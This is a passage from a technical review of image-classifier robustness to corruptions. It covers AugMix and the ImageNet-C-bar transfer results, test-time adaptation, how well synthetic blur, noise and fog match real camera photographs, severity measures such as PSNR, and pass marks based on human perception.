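AutoAugment improved accuracy in every row of the table except zoom blur, probably because its varied alterations don't teach the network to ignore one band of frequencies. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, developed a cheaper way to add variety, which needs no search for the best alterations. For each training picture, the program follows these steps:

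1. It makes three altered copies, each with one to three random operations, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing the number of colour levels.
2. It averages the three copies with random weights.
3. It averages the result with the original picture, again with a random weight.
4. It repeats the process to get a second mixed picture.
5. It trains the network to classify the original correctly and to give similar answers for all three versions.

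Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8 in the original and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 in the three copies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average of the copies is 0.42. Mixing this equally with the original gives 0.61. Mixing keeps the picture recognisable, whereas a long chain of operations could ruin it.

The last step adds a penalty to the usual training loss. If $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the network's probabilities for the three versions and $M$ is their average, the penalty is proportional to the Jensen–Shannon divergence

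$$\tfrac13\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\big)$$

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The divergence is zero if all three answers are identical. If the network is certain of "cat" for two versions and certain of "dog" for the third, it is 0.64.

On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix reduced the average error of four networks from 29.0% to 12.5%. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 categories, it reduced the error from 55.6% to 38.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded from AugMix every operation that also appears in the test, including brightness changes, contrast changes, noise and blur, so they could present the gains as robustness to unforeseen corruptions.

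### Do the gains depend on similar test corruptions?

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, questioned whether it is enough to leave out of training only the operations identical to the test corruptions. A picture averaged with a shifted copy of itself looks much like one with motion blur. In a small experiment, networks trained on overlaid copies with geometric changes, such as shifts, did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, although none had trained on blur. Networks trained on colour changes did no better than the ordinary network.

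Mintun and colleagues then measured similarity. They took a network with ordinary training and recorded how much each alteration changes the output of its last hidden layer, averaged over 100 pictures. For an augmentation scheme that can produce the alterations in a set $A$, the distance to a test corruption $c$ is

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\bar f_c\big\|$$

where $f(a)$ is the average change from alteration $a$, and $\bar f_c$ is the average change from the corruption. The formula takes the nearest alteration instead of the average one because networks can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy pictures was almost zero.

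One study trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations. Augmentations closer to a corruption generally meant fewer errors on it. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, though not for brightness.

To see what happens without such similarity, they built ImageNet-C-bar. They designed 30 new corruptions, selected the ten least similar to ImageNet-C and adjusted the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on both sets. They did this before looking at how any special training method performed. The table gives error rates, and the last column shows how much of the improvement on ImageNet-C carried over to ImageNet-C-bar.

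| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

DeepAugment alters training images by passing them through a modified network, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of them. Patch Gaussian and AugMix appear equally good on ImageNet-C. On corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, AugMix keeps more than half of its gain, but Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its own.

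AugMix's remaining gain also varies by corruption. Its error fell from 68.6% to 43.2% on one kind of noise, but only from 76.7% to 76.4% on "inverse sparkles", one of the new corruptions. If Mintun and colleagues had left out two of their ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have scored almost the same as ordinary training. Ten corruptions are a small sample, so a different selection could easily change the exact shares in the last column.

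Five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation did not do consistently worse on the new set than on ImageNet-C. A small vision transformer's error fell from 44.5% on ImageNet-C to 41.1% on the new set. The new set is therefore probably not just harder, which supports the explanation that the augmentations resembled ImageNet-C.

An experiment by Yin and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all but one of the available corruptions, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training for 12 of the 13 corruptions tested. For impulse noise it rose from 54% to 90%, but several other kinds of noise were still in the training set. For fog, which resembles fewer of the other corruptions, it rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

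Newer results suggest that transfer is not always so poor. *Suppress and Diversify* reports ResNet-50 scores on both test sets. AugMix lowered the mCE from 76.7% to 72.8% on ImageNet-C and from 79.4% to 74.8% on ImageNet-C-bar, so the whole gain carried over. The modern training recipe, which includes stronger augmentation, lowered the mCE by 10 points on ImageNet-C and 13 on ImageNet-C-bar. These results are not a direct replication of those from Mintun and colleagues, whose AugMix network improved on ImageNet-C by the equivalent of about 11 mCE points, compared with fewer than 4 here. The training probably differed. The results show that how well a method's gains transfer depends partly on how the method is applied.

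Mintun and colleagues recommend treating corruptions like any other data and keeping some that are unlike the training corruptions for the final test. The four extra corruptions in ImageNet-C are too similar to the main 15 for this purpose. A team that trains its classifier with simulated noise and blur, for instance, could reserve dead columns and glare for the final test. A good result would then be better evidence that the classifier can handle faults it wasn't trained on.

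### Protecting the early layers

Two papers from August 2026 describe methods that change how a network's first layers learn, instead of adding more varied pictures to the training data. These layers respond to simple features, such as edges and patches of colour, and every later layer depends on their output.

*Suppress and Diversify* reports that some filters' responses change much less than others when a picture is corrupted. In ResNet-18, switching off the less stable half of the first layer's filters left a smaller gap between clean and corrupted accuracy than switching off the more stable half. Early in training, the paper's method compares the filters' responses to clean and corrupted pictures, keeps the more stable half and replaces the others with flipped, transposed and shuffled copies of the stable ones. Training then continues as usual.

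This raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.7% and lowered its mCE from 76.7% to 72.4%. The extra computing time was negligible. Clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%.

The other paper, *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), reports that the early layers' responses to clean and corrupted pictures are most similar near the start of training and become less similar later. Freezing the early layers after a short period of training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting them instead to an earlier state partway through training, then letting them change only slowly, raised accuracy to 43.1%.

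The gains from freezing early layers are real, but the explanation that these layers learn robust features and then lose them is less certain. In tests with ResNet-18, freezing helped at every point tried between epoch 0 and epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training pictures), and earlier freezing helped slightly more. If epoch 0 means before any training, the layers frozen then still had their random starting values and had learned no features to preserve. The benefit would come from stopping later training from making them fragile.

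Both papers also tested transfer directly by combining their methods with AugMix. The figures are mean corruption error (mCE, lower is better) for the corrupted sets and accuracy for clean pictures.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 72.8% | 74.8% | 76.2% |
| AugMix with stable filters | 68.1% | 75.4% | 74.9% |
| AugMix (second paper's run) | 71.7% | 74.0% | 76.1% |
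| AugMix with early freezing | 70.8% | 73.6% | 76.2% |
| AugMix with resetting | 68.9% | 75.1% | 74.1% |

Selecting stable filters and resetting the early layers both improved results on ImageNet-C by several points but slightly worsened results on ImageNet-C-bar and clean images. Early freezing improved ImageNet-C results less but didn't worsen the other two. A team that tested only on ImageNet-C would therefore choose one of the two methods whose gains don't transfer. With ConvNeXt-base, however, selecting stable filters lowered the mCE by about 3 points on both test sets.

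### More data and larger models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They measured how often a picture that a model had classified correctly became an error after an alteration. The average covers six groups of alterations: random perturbations, two kinds of geometric masks, added objects, the ImageNet-C corruptions and changes of artistic style. For a training set of $x$ pictures, the best-fitting line gave a failure rate, in percent, of

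$$55.53-3.16\log_{10}x$$

Each tenfold increase in training data goes with a drop of about 3 percentage points in the predicted failure rate, which falls only from 36% to 23% over the full 18,000-fold range. A tenfold increase in model size goes with a drop of 13.4 points. Larger models also tend to have larger training sets (correlation 0.59), so part of the apparent benefit of data may come from model size.

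The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million pictures, had the lowest failure rate, at 10.3%. The trend line for training-set size predicts about 30% for that many pictures. SigLIP models, trained on about 155 times as many, came close but did not beat it. Many CLIP models did worse than the size of their training sets would suggest. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute these differences to data quality, because DINOv2's pictures were carefully selected and CLIP's came from the web with less filtering. The models also differ in size and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data quality.

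Training on web data doesn't guarantee high accuracy on unfamiliar damage either. Li and colleagues tested two vision transformers of similar size and almost identical accuracy on clean images, 85.4% and 85.5%. The one pretrained on two billion LAION images scored 36.4% on LAION-C, compared with 47.1% for the one pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-21k. The LAION model also divides images into coarser patches, which may explain some of the difference.

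Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on pictures with coloured geometric masks and found another limit to transfer. The networks learned to handle masks of other shapes but not masks in new colours. People recognised more than 93% of the masked pictures even at the highest opacity tested.

### Adapting while in use

All these methods are applied before the classifier is deployed. Test-time adaptation adjusts the classifier during deployment, using the unlabeled images it receives.

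The simplest way to adapt a trained network to changed pictures is to update its normalisation. Many networks rescale each internal signal using its average and standard deviation from training. Suppose these were 10 and 2 in training, but fog changes them to 6 and 1. A value of 7 is then one standard deviation above the foggy average, but a network using the old figures treats it as 1.5 below average. Recalculating both figures from the latest batch of pictures corrects this.

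Tent, a widely used method, also adjusts the network to lower the entropy of its predictions, which concentrates the probability on fewer categories. With two categories, for example, moving from probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the entropy from 0.67 to 0.33. Tent does this whether or not the most probable category is correct.

*Suppress and Diversify* compares eight adaptation methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Updating the normalisation gave 31.5% accuracy, Tent 37.3% and the best method, RMT, 42.2%. The comparison has no unadapted network as a baseline, so it doesn't show how much each method improved accuracy. Selecting stable filters during training raised accuracy for all eight methods by 0.4 to 3.2 points, so robust training is still useful with adaptation.

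Adaptation can make a classifier's confidence less reliable. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran Tent on CIFAR-10 pictures with Gaussian noise. The calibration error tripled during the run because the network became overconfident. The noise stayed the same throughout, so the adaptation caused the change. A system that sends uncertain pictures to a person would send fewer over time, even if the classifier were still making many mistakes.

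Nam and colleagues propose instead measuring confidence by how often the network's answer stays the same under small random changes to the average and spread of its early signals. These changes alter the picture's style but mostly preserve its content. If 15 of 20 altered versions give the original answer, the initial confidence is 75%, which the program lowers if the network seems to be falling back on the same few answers. This reduced the calibration error by an average of 13 percentage points compared with conventional methods. The method can't detect an error that stays the same in every version.

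Adaptation also makes a sweep harder to interpret, because the prediction for one picture depends on the pictures before it. A classifier that has adapted to 10,000 foggy pictures may do well on the next foggy one and badly on the first clear one. ImageNet-C usually presents long runs of a single corruption, so the classifier has time to adjust, but a classifier in a car entering a tunnel has almost none. Tests of adaptive classifiers should therefore use realistic sequences that include sudden changes, and the results should include whether the classifier is reset at each severity.

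## How well synthetic perturbations match real cameras

A classifier that correctly labels 70% of artificially blurred pictures won't necessarily label 70% of badly focused photographs correctly. People who call a perturbation realistic can mean three different things:

- The altered picture looks like a bad photograph to a person.
- Its pixel values vary in the same way as those of a bad photograph.
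- Classifiers that do well on altered pictures also do well on bad photographs.

The third claim doesn't follow from the first. Ford and colleagues' test with lightly compressed files showed that a difference people can hardly see can remove most of a network's accuracy.

The second claim depends on which statistics the tester compares. Suppose simulated and real noise both have a standard deviation of 10 grey levels, but the real noise forms blotches four pixels wide because the camera has smoothed it. If the software shrinks the picture by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, the simulated noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel, falls to 2.5 grey levels. Blotches that line up with the blocks stay at 10, so the real noise is four times as strong as the simulated noise when it reaches the classifier.

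The third claim is enough to choose between classifiers, but not to guarantee a level of accuracy. If classifier A scores 60% on simulated blur and 45% on real blur, and classifier B scores 50% and 40%, the ranking is the same on both, but the simulated scores overstate how accurate each classifier is on real blur.

### Corruption scores and ordinary new photographs

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested the third claim in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, including 38 corruptions, adversarial attacks and seven natural distribution shifts. They counted a shift as natural if nobody had edited the pictures.

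Better models usually do better on every test set, so a plain comparison of scores would mix robustness with general accuracy. To separate them, the researchers fitted a curve $\beta$ to 78 models without special robustness training. The curve gives the accuracy on the new test set that a model's clean accuracy predicts. They then defined effective robustness as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

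Suppose ordinary models with 76% clean accuracy typically score 64% on the new photographs. A specially trained model with the same clean accuracy that scores 66% on them has an effective robustness of 2 points. A specially trained model with 80% clean accuracy that scores 68% would have none if ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy also typically score 68%.

Their main comparison used ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions, and -0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. The other natural shifts led to similar conclusions. Taori and colleagues concluded that current measures of synthetic robustness predict robustness to natural shifts weakly at best.

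Training on much more data was the main exception, but it did not help consistently. In the best case, it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network, trained on 300 times as much data as usual, had an effective robustness of -0.23 points.

This comparison provides limited evidence about cameras. Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly for the ordinary models, and the remaining variation was too small to correlate strongly with corruption robustness or much else. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the clearest positive exceptions scored only about 1 to 2 points higher than their clean accuracy predicted, and some of that gap could be chance.

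The natural shifts were also not selected for poor image quality. Four came from collecting pictures in a different way, two from differences between neighbouring video frames, and one from choosing photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Some of these pictures may be blurred or dark, but the study doesn't isolate them. The study is strong evidence against treating a corruption score as a measure of general robustness, but much weaker evidence on whether simulated blur predicts the effect of real blur.

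### Photographs that are actually blurred

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested this more directly in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). They collected 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet categories by searching Flickr for the category names together with the word "blurry". They compared errors on these photographs with errors on the four simulated blurs in ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates for versions of ResNet-50.

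| Training | Clean ImageNet | Simulated blur | Real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| Extra pretraining data | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |

The two blur columns rank the networks almost identically. The correlation between the columns is 0.88 across all nine versions of ResNet-50 in the study, and 0.96 without the adversarially trained network. With 1,000 photographs, each real error rate has a margin of about ±3 points, so the difference between the top and bottom of the table is clear, but the order in the middle is uncertain.

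The sizes of the gains match less well. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix reduced the error rate by 20 points on simulated blur but only 7 on real blur, so about a third of the gain carried over. Extra pretraining data reduced it by 6 points on simulated blur and 3.9 on real blur, so about two thirds carried over. This fits Mintun and colleagues' argument that some augmentations do well on ImageNet-C because they resemble its corruptions. In this comparison, an engineer could use the simulated test to choose the best network, but not to estimate how many errors it would avoid on real blur.

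The photographs have no sharp versions for comparison, so the study can't show how much of the 58.7% error rate comes from blur. People may also use the word "blurry" for deliberate effects, and photographs they delete for poor quality never reach Flickr. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-C tracks performance on real-world corruptions. Their evidence supports this for blur, but they had no equivalent sets of photographs with real noise, fog or snow.

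"The Many Faces of Robustness" also reports a test with a real change of camera. A ResNet-50 trained to sort Google Street View pictures into 20 kinds of business misclassified 27.2% of pictures from the newer camera system and 28.6% from an older one. It misclassified 56.7% of pictures from France, where the shopfronts were unfamiliar because it had been trained on North American ones. AugMix and DeepAugment, which alter texture and image quality during training, did little to help. AugMix lowered all three error rates only slightly, and DeepAugment raised them.

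### Why the two findings are compatible

The two studies disagree mainly because they test different kinds of change. Networks that cope with simulated blur can cope better with real blur without being any better at recognising new objects, viewpoints or buildings. The studies also use different measures, since one subtracts the effect of clean accuracy and the other compares raw errors, but this can't fully explain the disagreement. DeepAugment with AugMix made 7 points fewer errors than ordinary training on blurry pictures but slightly more on clean ones, so better clean accuracy did not cause the gain.

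The size of the correlations depends on the measure used. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) compared plain losses of accuracy across 21 models. Losses on ImageNetV2 correlated with scores on the established benchmarks ImageNet-C (about 0.86) and ImageNet-P (about 0.92). Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 for corruptions. The two studies used different models, but much of the gap probably arises because Laugros and colleagues did not adjust for general accuracy, and a more accurate network tends to lose less on both test sets.

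Averaged over five natural test sets, the correlations for the two benchmarks were 0.70 and 0.65. Laugros and colleagues tried to improve on these results by choosing corruptions more carefully. They trained networks on each of 40 corruptions and grouped corruptions together when training on one helped with another. The six resulting categories included blurs, lighting changes, colour distortions and changes of shape. Models' losses under two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 within a category and 0.10 across categories, so a model's score on one blur does little to predict its score on colour distortions.

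They then built thousands of random benchmarks. With six corruptions from two categories, the average correlation with the natural test sets was 0.67. Covering all six categories raised it to 0.72 with one corruption from each, and to 0.75 with three from each. Even a correlation of 0.75 leaves almost half of the variation between models unexplained.

Coverage matters because real bad photographs have flaws that ImageNet-C leaves out. Bafghi and Gurari (2023), in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, labelled 8,900 phone photographs by blind people who wanted to know what was in front of them. Quality labels were available for 7,147 of these:

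| Flaw | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Poor framing | 3,755 |
| Blur | 2,528 |
| Rotation | 1,112 |
| Too bright | 320 |
| Too dark | 287 |
| Obstruction | 169 |

ImageNet-C tests neither of the flaws in the first and third rows. It also applies one flaw at a time, whereas the 5,193 flawed photographs have 8,171 flaws in total, so many have more than one. Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 models and found that they struggled with flawed photographs. Weighting all flaws equally would give darkness as much influence as poor framing, although poor framing was 13 times as common among these photographers. A fixed factory camera would have a very different mixture of flaws.

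### Photographing the same picture in good and bad conditions

Blurry and sharp photographs from the web differ in content as well as quality. Controlled capture removes the difference in content by photographing the same picture under many settings. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* describes ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 photographs of 2,000 ImageNet pictures shown on a screen in a darkened room. The photographs vary in ISO, shutter speed, aperture and whether two ceiling lamps were on or off.

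The settings cover a wide range. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 correctly classified 79.0% of the photographs taken at the best manual setting and 4.5% at the worst, compared with 86.3% of the originals. These figures are for 200 categories, which makes the task easier than full ImageNet. Some photographs had lost nearly all their visible detail.

The researchers also trained ResNet-50 further in several ways and tested it on both kinds of damage.

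| Further training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic digital changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Basic changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Cropping and flipping, half studio photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| All digital changes, half studio photographs | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

DeepAugment and AugMix gained almost 6 points on ImageNet-C but lost 1.3 on the real photographs. Training on studio photographs gained more than 5 points on ImageNet-ES, but the test used the same room, screen and kind of capture, so some of the gain may be specific to that studio.

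In the same study, however, a published ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix averaged 61.4% over the manual settings, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The study lists a larger pretraining dataset for the augmented network, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of augmentation. Together, the two results show that a gain on ImageNet-C can disappear on a real camera, but they don't establish whether these methods help with badly exposed photographs.

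Baek and colleagues tested 12 models on both these screen photographs and the prints of ImageNet-ES Diverse, so the models' rankings can be compared across two real captures of the same kind of material. The table gives accuracy with automatic exposure.

| Model | Original pictures | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 86.0% | 32.1% | 17.6% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0% | 53.2% | 36.2% |
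| SwinV2-B, a vision transformer | 91.9% | 60.0% | 30.8% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 62.8% |
| Average of 12 models | 90.7% | 59.8% | 34.2% |

DINOv2-g did best on both sets of real photographs, but the order of the augmented ResNet-50 and SwinV2-B reversed. Model rankings can therefore differ even between sets of real photographs. The effects of adaptation methods differed too. Updating ResNet-18's normalisation or running Tent lowered its accuracy on the screen photographs from 39.2% to 30.7–34.2%, but raised it on the prints from 13.1% to 15.8–20.0%.

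Tests that use a real camera can still be unrealistic in other ways. On the screen photographs, accuracy was 59.8% with automatic exposure, below the 65.6% average for the 27 manual settings, even though many of those settings were poor. The camera's light meter may have overexposed the bright screen because the room was dark. For the prints, Yuan and colleagues found in a 2026 replication that print size and zoom had a large effect on accuracy. Flat prints also can't reproduce the shadows a lamp casts across a solid object.

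### Altering the light before the camera processes it

Testers can make simulations more realistic without new photographs by applying each change at the stage where it would really happen. For changes in light, blur and sensor faults, this means altering raw data and then running the ISP, as Cui and colleagues did for object detection. Undoing the tone curve and colour correction of a finished picture is only a rough substitute, because it can't restore clipped highlights or detail that noise reduction has removed.

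The noise settings should come from the camera the system will use. An engineer can photograph a plain grey card at several exposures and plot the variance of the raw values against their mean. Suppose the variance is 54 at a mean of 100 and 204 at a mean of 400. The gain is the slope of the line, $(204-54)/(400-100)=0.5$. The line meets the vertical axis at a variance of 4, so the read noise has a standard deviation of 2. The engineer can use these two numbers instead of an arbitrary severity level, but they describe only the sensor. The ISP may later smooth or sharpen the noise, and a substitute ISP may do this differently from the manufacturer's.

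Distance is another thing that most simulations leave out. ImageNet-3DCC, which Kar, Yeo and colleagues introduced in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022), adds it by estimating a depth for every part of an ImageNet picture. The software can then vary defocus with distance, or make fog thicker further away. A standard fog model gives each pixel the value

$$y=x\,e^{-\kappa d}+a\,(1-e^{-\kappa d})$$

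where $x$ is the clear value, $d$ is the distance, $\kappa$ is the density of the fog and $a$ is its brightness. With $\kappa=0.02$ per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 82% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. A flat layer of fog would treat both alike.

Depth also affects motion blur when the camera moves sideways. Suppose a camera on a vehicle has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and moves at 10 metres per second with a 10-millisecond exposure. It travels 0.1 metre during the exposure, so a post 5 metres away smears by $1{,}000\times0.1/5=20$ pixels and a building 50 metres away by 2. Applying a single blur kernel to the whole image can't reproduce both amounts of blur.

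The weak point of depth-based blur is the depth estimate. A single photograph doesn't determine distance, and estimates often go wrong around hair, glass and thin branches. If the software places part of a dog's ear in the background, it blurs that part too. The image can look convincing at first glance even when the blur has removed a feature the classifier needs.

### From a camera specification to an accuracy curve

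The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is open-source software for running such simulations. It can use pyBSM, a library that models light travelling through the air, the lens and the sensor. The user can enter a pixel size, a bit depth, an amount of camera vibration or the strength of air turbulence instead of a severity from 1 to 5.

Pixel size shows how such a parameter reaches the classifier. Suppose a drone flies 100 metres above the ground with 4-micrometre pixels and a lens with a focal length of 8 millimetres. Each pixel covers

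$$\frac{100\ \text{m}\times 4\ \mu\text{m}}{8\ \text{mm}}=5\ \text{cm}$$

of ground, so a car 4.5 metres long spans 90 pixels. With 8-micrometre pixels behind the same lens, it spans 45. The larger pixels each collect four times as much light, which doubles the signal-to-noise ratio if shot noise dominates. A sweep over pixel size would therefore trade detail against noise, and its accuracy curve could have a peak in the middle. A plain blur or noise sweep can't reveal this.

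RichardWebster and Veenhuis, in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, document a complete evaluation with NRTK, though they sweep haze and water droplets and only describe the pyBSM options. They follow these steps for haze:

1. Take one aerial photograph and run YOLOv11, a program that finds and labels objects. It finds 5 people, 15 cars, 2 trucks and a motorcycle.
2. Save these detections as the reference.
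3. Make 30 copies of the photograph, with a haze factor that rises from 0 to 2.7.
4. Run the program on each copy and score how well its detections match the reference.
5. Plot the score against the haze factor.

The score, mean average precision, is 1 if every detection matches. It falls almost linearly to zero at a factor of about 2.5, with small objects lost first. In a sample report, RichardWebster and Veenhuis suggest that operating above a factor of 1.5 would require countermeasures or further training.

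The haze threshold of 1.5 needs more support. The program's own answers on the clear picture serve as the reference, so the curve measures the stability of those answers, not their accuracy, and a car that the program missed in the clear picture never counts as an error. No conversion from the haze factor to visibility in metres is given, so a pilot couldn't tell when it passes 1.5. The test also used only one photograph, which they acknowledge is too few.

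Their explanation of the curve also doesn't match the published code. They say nearby objects survive longer because a depth map puts the densest haze at the horizon, but the code for the sweep doesn't supply a depth map, and without one the software treats the scene as flat. Nearby objects may have survived longer simply because they appear larger.

As validation, they check that a haze factor of zero gives a score of 1. This shows that the scoring software works, but a completely unrealistic haze model would also pass. They present no comparison with real hazy photographs and recommend synthetic tests as a complement to field data. They advise repeating the droplet test with several random arrangements because position matters, but their own curve uses one random seed.

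Validating a pyBSM sweep would take measurements at each of the three levels of realism. An engineer could photograph a sharp edge and a grey card with the real camera and compare the blur and noise with those in the simulation. They could then photograph the same labelled scenes with two cameras, simulate the worse camera from the better one's pictures, and compare the classifier's accuracy on the simulated and real versions. Agreement for several classifiers would support using the simulation to rank them. The starting pictures must also contain more information than the camera under study can record. An 8-bit JPEG, for example, can't show what a system would lose by moving from a 16-bit sensor to an 8-bit one.

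### Sorting perturbations by cause and measuring their strength

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, May 2026) proposes describing every perturbation by both its cause and its appearance. The four causes are the environment, the sensor and optics, the image signal processor (ISP) and other processing, and faults in data transfer or elsewhere in the system. Appearance covers effects such as noise, blur, colour and obstruction. The paper groups the combinations of cause and appearance into 12 classes.

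A badly focused lens and excessive noise reduction both soften a picture. Blur from the lens depends on distance, while blur from noise reduction depends on the image signal processor's settings, so a classifier's results on one may be a poor guide to its results on the other. An engineer can use a list of corruptions grouped by cause to check whether a sweep covers every stage of a camera. However, the listed cause is only a label and doesn't mean that the test reproduces that stage. ImageNet-C's defocus blur is listed under sensor and optics, although the software applies it to a finished picture.

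The larger change is in how testers compare severity. Becker and colleagues keep each benchmark's own levels but measure how much each level alters the picture. One of their three measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between the clean and altered pixel values. A lower PSNR means a larger change. At 27.5 decibels, the typical difference is about 11 grey levels, and at 20.8 it is about 23. The other two measures are SSIM, which compares local structure, and LPIPS, which compares a neural network's responses to the two pictures. The table gives PSNR for versions of the ImageNet-C corruptions and for one blur from ARNIQA, a project on rating image quality.

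| Perturbation | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C version | 27.5 | 22.9 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian blur, ARNIQA version | 50 (no change) | 27.4 | 21.3 |
| Defocus blur, ImageNet-C version | 24.6 | 22.2 | 20.7 |
| Fog, ImageNet-C version | 13.9 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Elastic distortion, ImageNet-C version | 14.4 | 18.7 | 18.2 |

Level 1 Gaussian blur in one collection is about as strong as level 3 in the other, so two reports of "Gaussian blur, severity 3" can describe quite different tests. The elastic distortion gets weaker between levels 1 and 3 by this measure.

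Perturbations with equal PSNR aren't necessarily equally difficult for a classifier. By PSNR, the mildest fog changes a picture far more than the strongest defocus. LPIPS reverses the order, scoring the fog 0.21 and the defocus 0.53 (higher means a larger change). Fog shifts the brightness of large areas, which adds up to a big pixel difference, while defocus removes detail. Becker and colleagues therefore use the measures to describe the picture, not to predict a model's errors.

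The measurements can also reveal software faults. The ARNIQA version of impulse noise left the pictures unchanged at all five levels. Its mildest JPEG setting had a PSNR of 4.9 decibels, which implies a typical error of about 145 grey levels, far more than ordinary compression could cause. The two Gaussian blurs with nearly equal PSNR (27.5 and 27.4 decibels) and LPIPS differ 27-fold in SSIM, so the program may have calculated SSIM differently for the two collections. These results need correction before anyone uses them to compare benchmarks.

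Becker and colleagues applied 59 perturbations to 5,000 pictures and tested object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. The perturbations include 16 faults in cameras, ISPs and circuit boards, such as failed correction of bad pixels. Perturbations at the same level again reduced performance by very different amounts, and some camera and system faults caused abrupt failures unlike those from ordinary corruptions. Becker and colleagues have not yet tested classifiers.

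All three measures need a clean copy of the same picture, so they can't rate a bad photograph from the web. A tester can get both versions by putting a camera on a tripod and photographing a still scene in good and bad conditions. After correcting any small shift between the two photographs, which would inflate the measured difference, the tester can look for the simulated severity that produces the same change. If the classifier's accuracy at that severity also matches its accuracy on the real bad photographs, the tester has a reason to trust the simulation for that camera and that kind of damage.

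## How much perturbation a classifier should tolerate, and how to check the whole range

A sweep shows how accuracy falls as a perturbation gets stronger, but not how much of a fall is acceptable. An engineer needs a pass mark, such as "no loss of accuracy up to this much blur", and a reason for choosing it. One proposal bases the pass mark on human eyesight, so that the classifier should recognise the object in an altered picture if people still can.

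### A requirement based on human trials

*Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the engineer pick a kind of change that people cope with, define it as a formula with an adjustable strength, and find the range of strengths that leaves human perception unaffected. Within that range, some outputs should stay the same, while others should change with the picture. If a car moves to the left, its label should still be "car", but the box that a detector draws around it should move left too.

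One example used a formula instead of human trials to set the limit for invisible noise. The formula, VSNR, measures whether people can see a distortion, and it gave a limit of 0.067 for the noise variance in one road scene. The object detector YOLO v4 mistook a sign for a traffic light at a variance of only 0.001. The limit looks wrong, because on the usual scale from 0 to 1 a variance of 0.067 means a standard deviation of 66 grey levels, which anyone would notice. The mistake is still worrying, because the noise that misled YOLO had a standard deviation of only about 8 grey levels.

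Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used experiments with people to set the limit. The procedure has five steps:

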